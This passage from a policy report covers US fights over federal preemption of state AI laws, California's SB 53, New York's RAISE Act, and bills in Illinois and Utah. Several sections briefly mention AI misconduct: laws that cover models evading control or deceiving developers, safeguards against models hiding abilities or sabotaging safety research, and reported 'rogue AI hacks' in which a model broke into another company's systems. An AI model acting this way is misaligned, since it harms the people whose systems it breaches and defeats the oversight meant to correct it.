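ControlAI is the closest successor to CAIP in its message. It campaigns openly on the risk of human extinction from AI and has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. The AI Policy Network also lobbies Congress about superintelligence, mainly as a national security issue.

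Neither had clearly taken over CAIP's work of drafting a comprehensive federal law. The former research fellow knew of no advocacy group still doing it after the closure. By 2026, however, a bill in Congress contained a similar idea. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the bill would give CAISI $100 million a year and have it manage a system of "independent verification organizations". This resembles CAIP's proposal for private auditors working under a federal office, but there is no evidence that the bill's drafters got the idea from CAIP.

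## The fight against federal preemption of state AI laws in 2025

When the Center for AI Policy ran out of money in June 2025, Congress was far from passing the kind of law the center wanted. State legislatures were moving faster, and New York's had just passed a bill that would make developers of powerful models test them for safety. But that month the Senate was debating whether to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years.

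### A ten-year ban in a budget bill

The ban, known as the moratorium, was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's tax and spending package. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22. The moratorium covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It exempted laws that impose criminal penalties. Automated decision systems include software that screens job applicants or sets rents, so many of the laws at risk did not concern frontier models. The Markup, a news outlet, cited a Stanford count of 131 AI regulations that 43 states had enacted since 2016.

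When Congress overrides state laws, it usually puts a national rule in their place, as it did for trucking in 1994, but the moratorium came with none. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the idea of a moratorium to a May 2024 blog post by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that Google and Amazon partly fund. In later comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked for preemption, and the trade group TechNet suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed.

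The House text went further than most of these requests. One of its main supporters was Rep. Jay Obernolte, who had sponsored the 2024 House bill to authorize AISI. In February he had told a tech conference, "We can't preempt something with nothing."

Supporters used a budget reconciliation bill, which deals with taxes and spending, because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Byrd Rule excludes provisions that have too little to do with the budget, and the Senate parliamentarian decides which ones qualify. A ban on enforcing state laws doesn't obviously cost or save the federal government anything.

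Sen. Ted Cruz, who had blocked the Senate's AISI bill in 2024, got around this by requiring states to accept the moratorium if they wanted a share of the $500 million he added to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays states to extend internet access. The parliamentarian approved this version over the weekend of June 21.

The ruling surprised both sides. Vance and Jason Van Beek had both predicted that the provision would be struck. Van Beek, chief government affairs officer at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and a former aide to Senate Majority Leader John Thune, had thought the moratorium was "so very clearly a policy proposal" that the Byrd Rule would stop it. He told Obsolete that he had not expected to have this fight so early.

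### What the states stood to lose

BEAD already had $42.45 billion, and the opponents' lawyers tried to show that Cruz's condition could apply to all of it. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, argued that the text let the Commerce Department cancel grants it had already promised and attach the moratorium when it reissued them. Cruz maintained that the condition applied only to the new money. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) sided with Cantwell in comments to Axios (2025).

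The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, also thought a court would probably read the text Cantwell's way. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) noted that the text said states may not "enforce" AI laws and did not limit the penalty to a loss of funds, so AI companies could probably have sued to block those laws. This was another weakness because the Byrd Rule would allow the moratorium only as a necessary condition of federal spending, and it is hard to describe a right to sue for companies outside the grant agreement as such a condition.

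On June 26 the parliamentarian reopened her decision, and the moratorium's supporters changed the text so that a state would risk its existing grant only if it took some of the new $500 million. That was still a bad deal for rural states. Montana and New York were due to receive similar amounts from BEAD, but Obsolete calculated that Montana's share equaled 22 percent of its state budget, while New York's equaled 0.3 percent. States with small budgets, many of them Republican, would therefore have felt the most pressure to give up their power to regulate AI. In many states the governor alone could have made that decision, and it would have bound later governors too.

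### The campaign against the moratorium

Much of the opposition came from outside AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee (2025) cited forty state attorneys general who opposed the moratorium. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, sent congressional leaders a letter signed by 16 other Republican governors. The governors endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but refused to support a provision that took away their power to protect citizens, as Woolf reported in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. The Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed the moratorium.

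ARI did much of the organizing among safety groups. It helped bring together more than 130 advocacy groups and, separately, 260 state legislators, according to MacKenzie's *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*. With Accountable Tech and Public Citizen, two groups that campaign against corporate power, ARI gathered over 25,000 petitions in two weeks, according to MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*. On June 26, ARI held a press conference with Republican state lawmakers, who were more likely than a Washington nonprofit to persuade Republican senators. FLI lobbied senators, and Van Beek's years with Thune gave it unusual knowledge of how the Senate worked.

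ARI said little about catastrophic risk in its press releases and warned that the moratorium would halt laws on children's online safety, artists' rights and transparency. Encode's statement was about deepfake pornography and scams against the elderly. Cantwell's staff quoted it in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The bluntest warning about losing control of AI came from Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, who said she would not vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines".

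The safety groups kept their full position and asked for the complete removal of the ban, which would protect frontier safety bills along with other state AI laws. Most existing state laws dealt with the harms the groups named, so by focusing on those harms they also described the immediate damage more accurately than they would have by focusing on catastrophic risk. The drawback is that senators could vote with ARI and Encode without learning anything about catastrophic risk.

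Polls favored the opponents. On June 18, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, and YouGov surveyed 763 people who had voted in 2024. The institute's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* reports that 55 percent opposed "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years", 18 percent supported it and 27 percent were not sure. Trump voters opposed it by more than 20 points.

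The institute had already criticized the moratorium, but its poll question was fair, and the 37-point gap is too large to be explained by sampling error of three or four points. The question did omit the main argument for the moratorium, that companies would otherwise face 50 sets of rules, and more than a quarter of voters had no opinion. ARI's petition release used a less careful poll from Common Sense, in which 81 percent of voters agreed with a long statement that ended "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

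### The last days

By the final week of June, the opponents were close to enough votes. Axios (2025) calculated that if every Democrat voted to remove the provision, four Republicans would have to join them. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky had signed a letter asking Thune to remove it. The Texas Tribune (2025) counted a fourth Republican, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, among the most ardent opponents.

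Cruz and Blackburn then negotiated a compromise that shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. But the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law & AI warned that this phrase would lead to many lawsuits and that the exemptions seemed not to cover the laws they were meant to protect.

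Blackburn turned against the deal after Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and others complained to her office. She then introduced an amendment with Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, to remove the moratorium entirely. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said the outcome was decided by a move on the Senate floor at about one in the morning, when "everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there". The amendment passed 99 to 1 early on July 1.

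The margin is weak evidence of what senators thought of the moratorium. Cruz himself voted to remove it. In *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, Erwin, who supported the moratorium, called the vote "an agreement to drop the issue for the sake of the broader package". Once the provision was going to lose, its remaining supporters, who still wanted to pass the tax cuts, had no reason to defend it. The list of known opponents suggests that more than 50 senators would have opposed the moratorium in a contested vote.

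The House vote is also a poor measure of support for the moratorium, because members were voting on the whole package. Greene said she had not known the moratorium was in it.

### How much credit the safety groups can claim

The safety groups helped win a narrow contest, but they were responsible for few of its decisive moments. Hawley opposed the moratorium early on. In the final hours, pressure from Bannon seems to have influenced Blackburn more than any petition did. The governors and attorneys general had their own reasons to protect state power.

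Several organizations also claim the same work. Obsolete credits Demand Progress, a technology policy group that isn't focused on catastrophic risk, with organizing more than 140 civil society groups. That coalition may overlap heavily with the one ARI says it "helped to organize", wording that is consistent with Obsolete's account.

The influence of the legal work is easier to trace. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, quoted the Institute for Law & AI to explain why a state could lose all its broadband money, so the institute's reading had reached the Republicans whose votes were in doubt. The parliamentarian reopened the same question on June 26. But Cantwell had been making the same argument, and Arnold and Bullock themselves thought the parliamentarian might already have found the problem.

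The industry may have helped its opponents by seeking such a sweeping ban on state AI laws. A political consultant who advised groups opposing the moratorium told Obsolete that its breadth made it harder for national Democrats to speak against any state AI law. Pressure from prominent Democrats had helped defeat California's SB 1047 in 2024. If the consultant was right, the moratorium fight gave New York's frontier safety bill some protection from similar pressure.

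### The defense bill

Republican leaders tried again that fall to preempt state AI laws. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) dates the attempt to November 17, when reports appeared that House leaders might put preemption in the annual defense bill. Trump backed the effort on social media, writing that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also supported a moratorium, according to S&P Global (2025).

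Many of the summer's opponents still opposed the ban. PYMNTS reported that Hawley and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, were against adding it to the defense bill, as were the Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. The defense bill was also a harder route in one respect because, unlike the budget bill, it couldn't pass the Senate by a simple majority. The attempt failed, as did the effort to put the GAIN AI Act's chip rules in the same bill.

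The White House was also preparing an executive order against state AI laws. Duball reported in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* that a draft had leaked by November 19. Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14365, on December 11.

### What the December order could do

A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Congress can override one, a court can strike one down, and a federal agency can sometimes override one if Congress has given it the power. The law firm ZwillGen told clients in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) that state AI laws therefore remained enforceable. Trump's order gave federal agencies tasks that might weaken those laws or discourage states from passing more.

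| Agency | Task | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Created on January 9, 2026; backed xAI against Colorado in April and Minnesota in August |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state laws by March 11 | No list published as of April |
| NTIA, Commerce's telecommunications agency | Say which states can't use their leftover broadband money | States still waiting for full guidance on September 30 |
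| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when its consumer protection powers override state rules on AI output | Draft published in July, almost four months late |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones | Not due until 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |

The broadband condition repeated Cruz's method. This time it put at stake about $21 billion that states had left over after planning their networks (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). With the guidance delayed, no state has clearly lost money over an AI law, but a legislature considering one can't be sure that its state won't. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported at the end of September that senators were pressing the agency for an answer.

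Other steps depend on the missing Commerce list. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, Commerce was supposed to use the list to refer state laws to the Justice Department, and the FCC's deadline runs from the list's publication. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* cited the delays as a reason to doubt how forcefully the administration could follow through.

### Its limits in law

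Critics say Congress never gave the FCC or the FTC the power to preempt state AI laws. The FTC (2026), which enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices, argued that Colorado's AI law, which targets discrimination by algorithms, appears to force companies to alter what their models produce. It said that federal regulation implicitly overrides any such law where the two conflict. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, replied that the FTC can't preempt state laws that Congress has left in place. It also thought the FTC's proposal violated free speech by letting the commission judge which AI answers were accurate.

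The FCC regulates communications networks, and 23 state attorneys general told it that state laws on deepfakes, rents and scams have nothing to do with running such networks (Duane Morris, *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*). The privacy group EPIC (2026) and two other organizations told the FCC that it had no jurisdiction over state AI laws.

The Justice Department can challenge state laws more directly, by asking a judge to strike them down. It first did so in April 2026, when it moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law, the only state law the December order had named. The department argued that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it requires companies to prevent unintended disparities and exempts discrimination meant to increase diversity.

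Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had decided on an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Colorado has since revised the law, but the order may not have been the reason, since Proskauer (2026) described efforts to amend and delay the law that were already under way.

Minnesota has done better so far. It banned AI "nudification", which produces fake nude images of real people, and xAI sued three days before the law took effect on August 1. The Justice Department filed a brief supporting xAI that cited the December order. The department complained that the ban was broad enough to cover an AI image of "a shirtless man in a swimming pool", according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

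On September 4 the judge refused to block the law while the case continues. According to CBS News, the judge found that xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown that it faced irreparable harm. The ruling doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. The department's decision to help xAI is hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children.

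Neither lawsuit concerns a law on catastrophic risk, so neither tests the frontier safety laws that ARI and Encode most wanted to keep. The order also has not stopped legislatures from writing more of them. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from June, quoted a Future of Privacy Forum director who said states had introduced more AI bills than in 2025, including some from Republicans. An Illinois bill providing for outside audits of frontier developers had passed with nearly unanimous support.

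### One national standard or fifty

Supporters of preemption point out that AI products cross state lines. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, argued in Fortune (2025) that the federal government should therefore set the rules, to avoid a patchwork of state laws. A startup that sells a model nationally would have to follow every state's rules, while Chinese rivals would face none of them at home. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a patchwork "would probably be a real mess". Thierer defended the December order in the R Street Institute's *Trump plans to sign order preempting state AI laws*, arguing that Congress was too dysfunctional to write a national policy.

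Opponents of preemption answer that state rules mostly differ without contradicting each other. When Obsolete asked for state AI laws that required companies to do incompatible things, Neil Chilson of the libertarian Abundance Institute pointed to 57 definitions of AI but gave no example of a true conflict. Companies can usually follow the strictest rule everywhere. The comparison with China is also weak, because China regulates AI more strictly than the United States.

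But even rules that don't conflict cost money to follow, and 57 definitions would require a lot of legal work. Following the strictest rule everywhere creates a different problem. Most large developers are in California, so its laws can set the terms for the whole country. Erwin argued that without preemption, Congress would "empower Sacramento at the expense of Nashville". Safety groups have reason to welcome California's influence, since a single strong state law could bind nearly every frontier developer, but it is harder to reconcile with the states' rights argument that brought Republican governors to their side.

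The groups' better argument was that preemption could leave nothing in place of the state laws. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that a moratorium without a federal plan would mean "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". The history of data privacy law supports this worry. California passed a privacy law in 2018 despite industry warnings about a patchwork of state rules, and by 2024 Congress still had not passed a national one.

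Many safety groups would prefer a national law if it were strong enough. CAIP had spent two years drafting one. After the July vote, ARI's president, Brad Carson, objected to freezing state laws "without a serious replacement", which left room for a deal. He did not say what the replacement would have to contain.

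## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and other states

When the Senate struck the moratorium in July 2025, no state had enacted a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. About a year later, California, New York and Illinois each had one, while Congress had passed nothing similar. But in California and New York, the bills' backers had to give up the strongest provisions before the governor would sign.

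### The bill Newsom vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, made the first serious attempt at a state frontier AI law in 2024 with SB 1047. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft and lobby for it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed three sponsors for SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action, the state arm of an economic policy group.

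SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill's successor, SB 1047 would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down completely before they started training it. They would also have had to hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused harm, the developer could have faced a penalty for a first offense of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or roughly $10 million for the cheapest model covered.

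Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that regulating only the largest models could create "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act, and he asked academic experts to recommend one. Newsom vetoed the bill before Trump won the 2024 election, so the change in Washington can't explain why the groups' next bill was milder.

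### What SB 53 requires

The experts reported in June 2025. Weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener expanded another bill, SB 53, to follow their advice. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* summed up that advice as "trust, but verify". Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, along with the Secure AI Project, another safety group. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was no longer a sponsor and is not on the Assembly's list of supporters.

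That list has 56 entries, including the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, Common Sense Media and several labor unions. It slightly overstates the coalition's size because Encode appears under three names and the Center for AI Policy is included although it had stopped work in June.

Encode AI argued that SB 53 would turn promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made into law. Anthropic agreed, warning that without the bill, developers could cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. SB 53 required much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, but it addressed the problem that a company can drop a voluntary commitment as soon as a rival does.

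Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), sets two levels of requirements. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state.

A company that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must do more:

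- **Framework:** It must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year.
- **Model reports:** When it releases a model, it must summarize its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved.
- **Internal use:** It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses itself, normally every three months.

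The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only from these larger companies. Smaller developers also have duties under the law but face no fines for violating them.

The California law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evades its developer's or user's control. AI safety groups got that last risk, loss of control, into the law three months after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick left it out of CAISI's mandate.

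They also had less need to change their vocabulary. The California Governor's Office promised "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), using a phrase from the title of the Biden order that Trump had revoked.

### What the sponsors conceded

SB 53 was already modest in July, and Wiener narrowed it further before the final votes to meet opponents' objections. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

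| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Updating the definitions | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Only employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
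| Incident reports | Several categories did not require actual harm | Most categories do |
| Risk assessments for internal models | Public | Confidential summaries |
| City and county rules on the same risks | Allowed | Preempted |

After spending June fighting federal preemption of state laws, the sponsors accepted state preemption of local laws in September. This was probably a minor concession, since few cities were likely to regulate frontier models.

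The loss of the audit requirement mattered more. Companies must still describe how they use outside evaluators, but they can comply with the law without letting any auditor check whether they follow their own frameworks.

Late amendments to SB 53 also weakened its protections for whistleblowers. Winshell (2025) criticized these changes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, and the law's text supports much of the criticism. SB 53 does not protect contractors who test models for dangerous abilities, or engineers outside the risk teams who report a danger that breaks no law. Older labor law still protects those engineers if they report a legal violation.

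Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, still objected that the revenue threshold would exempt small companies with dangerous models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They had a good point, because Newsom's own experts had also advised against thresholds based on company size. But one of the concessions to opponents, raising the threshold to $500 million, made this problem worse.

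### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. It demanded all his private communications about the bill, Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*.

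OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, a watchdog group that supported SB 53, and its founder, Tyler Johnston. Johnston said the company was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

OpenAI said the subpoenas were about its legal battle with Elon Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the brief and Encode's incomplete disclosure of its funding raised "legitimate questions" about whether it was working with OpenAI's competitors. In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Kwon said it was standard procedure for a sheriff to deliver subpoenas. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on harmonizing it with other standards.

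Encode answered that Musk did not fund it and that it would not hand over any documents. OpenAI had not replied by October. Kwon's explanation is a reasonable defense of asking who paid for Encode's work, but a poor one of asking for Calvin's messages about a California bill. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

Kwon made the comments on harmonization sound more innocuous than they were. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined Europe's AI code of practice. OpenAI was already testing models with CAISI, so that proposal might have exempted it from most of the law. The signed version has a much narrower provision, which lets the state accept a federal rule on incident reporting if that rule is at least as strict as the state's.

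The subpoenas put heavy pressure on Encode, an organization with three full-time employees, but do not seem to have changed the bill. Calvin called the period the most stressful of his career. He waited until after Newsom signed the bill to speak out because he did not want the story to become a fight between Encode and OpenAI.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored it. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the bill banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a provision close to one in SB 1047. The bill also required an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency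 Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul did not want to sign the RAISE Act. In December she proposed replacing its entire text with that of California's SB 53, Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. AI companies had been asking for a law closer to California's, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). An industry super PAC was already running ads against Bores, a candidate for Congress.

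The American Prospect reported that Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, and the trade group Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Supporters had also held one, so the money alone doesn't explain her decision. Her stated reason was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

At first Hochul treated her draft as a final offer. Legislators eventually won a few stronger terms, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the bill on December 19, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that had backed the bill all year, credited parents who had campaigned for it.

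Hochul signed the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* shows what legislators kept.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Full duties apply to | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Framework | Must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects | Must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
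| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Immediate danger to life | Report within 24 hours | The same |
| Registration | None | A statement every two years naming major owners, plus fees that pay for oversight |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
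| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None |

New York's office can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements. This may be the most valuable power the legislators saved, because it lets New York add some disclosure duties by regulation, while California must pass a new law to change its definitions.

The ban on unreasonably risky models and the annual audits both disappeared, and incident reporting became narrower. The San Francisco Public Press found that 12 lines copied from California's law had narrowed the reporting, and called the result in California "an exercise in post-disaster documentation". This is slightly overstated, because both laws also require a report when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. But if thieves copy a model's weights, the developer need not report the theft until it leads to death,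 injury or a catastrophe, by which time officials would have lost their best chance to limit the damage.

### Illinois and Utah in 2026

Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Hochul's proposal showed that a governor could easily use it that way. Other legislators could also start from a text that a large Democratic state had adopted and Anthropic had endorsed.

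Illinois adopted a stronger version of the California and New York laws. Its legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, described the act as mirroring the two earlier laws, with the same $500 million revenue threshold. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reported that it also requires annual independent audits. California had removed audits from its bill in September 2025 and New York had done so in its December deal, so the Illinois act gave safety groups a provision they had conceded in both states.

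The important test in a Republican state was in Utah, where state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked at Google, proposed HB 286 for the 2026 session. The bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans and summaries of risk assessments, much as SB 53 does. It would also have required child protection plans, which gave it a second group of supporters. According to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, Fiefia wrote the bill with help from AI experts and child safety groups and claimed that 90 percent of Utah voters supported it.

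A committee unanimously approved Utah's HB 286. Then, on February 12, the White House sent the state senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), saying the administration was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill". Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reported that officials had also told Fiefia, in several conversations, that no amendment would satisfy them.

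Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, publicly objected to White House pressure over the AI bill (KUER, *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026), but the bill failed. Other Utah bills, on deepfakes and companion chatbots, were still advancing two weeks after the memo (Cabrera, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*, 2026).

The White House had said its December order would spare state laws that protect children, but adding child protection did not save HB 286. The other bills survived, which suggests that the administration objected mainly to rules for frontier developers. Its memo also worked much faster than the lawsuits and funding conditions in the December order. But such pressure depends on party loyalty, and the administration could count on little of that in Illinois.

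### Compliance and enforcement so far

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project made the first public accusation that a company had violated the law. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI itself rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI released the model without them. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

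OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. Its tests suggested that this model couldn't, though it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this. It also called its framework's wording "ambiguous", but Calvin, who had helped pass the law, disagreed. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

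This case shows a weakness in the design of SB 53, which punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks and is therefore harder to enforce when their commitments are vague. Independent audits might have reduced the problem, because an auditor could have challenged the wording before the release. Still, SB 53 allowed the Midas Project to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law rather than just a promise.

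In September the Midas Project made another accusation against OpenAI. It claimed that the company had not published promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

By then California Attorney General Rob Bonta was investigating OpenAI over a hacking incident that involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to the company at the end of September. This was more serious than anything that had followed the February complaint, but SB 53 may not help Bonta much.

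*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the incident fell outside SB 53. Under that law, a model's break-in to another company's computers counts as a critical safety incident only if the model injures someone, does $1 billion in damage or deceives its developer. Wiener called the gap a mistake. Newsom responded to the hacks by ordering state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans, and his order revived parts of SB 1047 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

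Nobody outside government can yet judge how well companies report incidents. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services is not required to produce its first summary until January 2027. The fines are also small for these companies. An Encode staff member described OpenAI in 2025 as a half-trillion-dollar company, and a $1 million fine would be 0.0002% of that.

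### Do three states make a national standard?

Pritzker said he was acting because Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass a similar law. Supporters of the state laws hope that together they will work as a national framework.

The states' disclosure requirements are largely the same. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* found that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and use the same definition of catastrophic risk. Developers publish these documents on their websites, so readers in Utah get the same information as readers in California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies the same three elements in all three states' laws: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

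*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert, calls the act "another unique state standard", mainly because of its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. But a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will satisfy California too. Similarly, an audit for Illinois will probably examine models that the company sells everywhere, so Illinois may set the national practice on audits.

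The laws' effect on what companies do is harder to show. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, and Anthropic said the bill would formalize what it and others were doing. SB 53 made these practices more consistent and gave California the power to punish companies that break their commitments. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

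The standard also requires only disclosure. The ban in the original RAISE Act would have tried to set a minimum level of safety, but none of the three laws sets one. *Trust but Verify*, from the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), predicts that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

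## Campaign money in the 2026 midterm elections

Eight weeks after the Senate struck the moratorium in July 2025, AI investors announced plans to spend more than $100 million on elections. People from safety organizations responded with their own super PACs, and by November 2026 the safety side had spent more on congressional candidates than the industry had. Much of the advertising did not mention AI, so the results are weaker evidence of voters' views on AI than one might expect from the amount spent.

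### The industry's super PACs

The first backers of the super PAC network Leading the Future included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). Meta announced a separate super PAC for California the same month, and the news aggregator Particle News reported that the company planned to spend tens of millions of dollars through it. A New York Times headline cited in the wiki article *Leading the Future* put the pledges to new pro-AI super PACs at $200 million.

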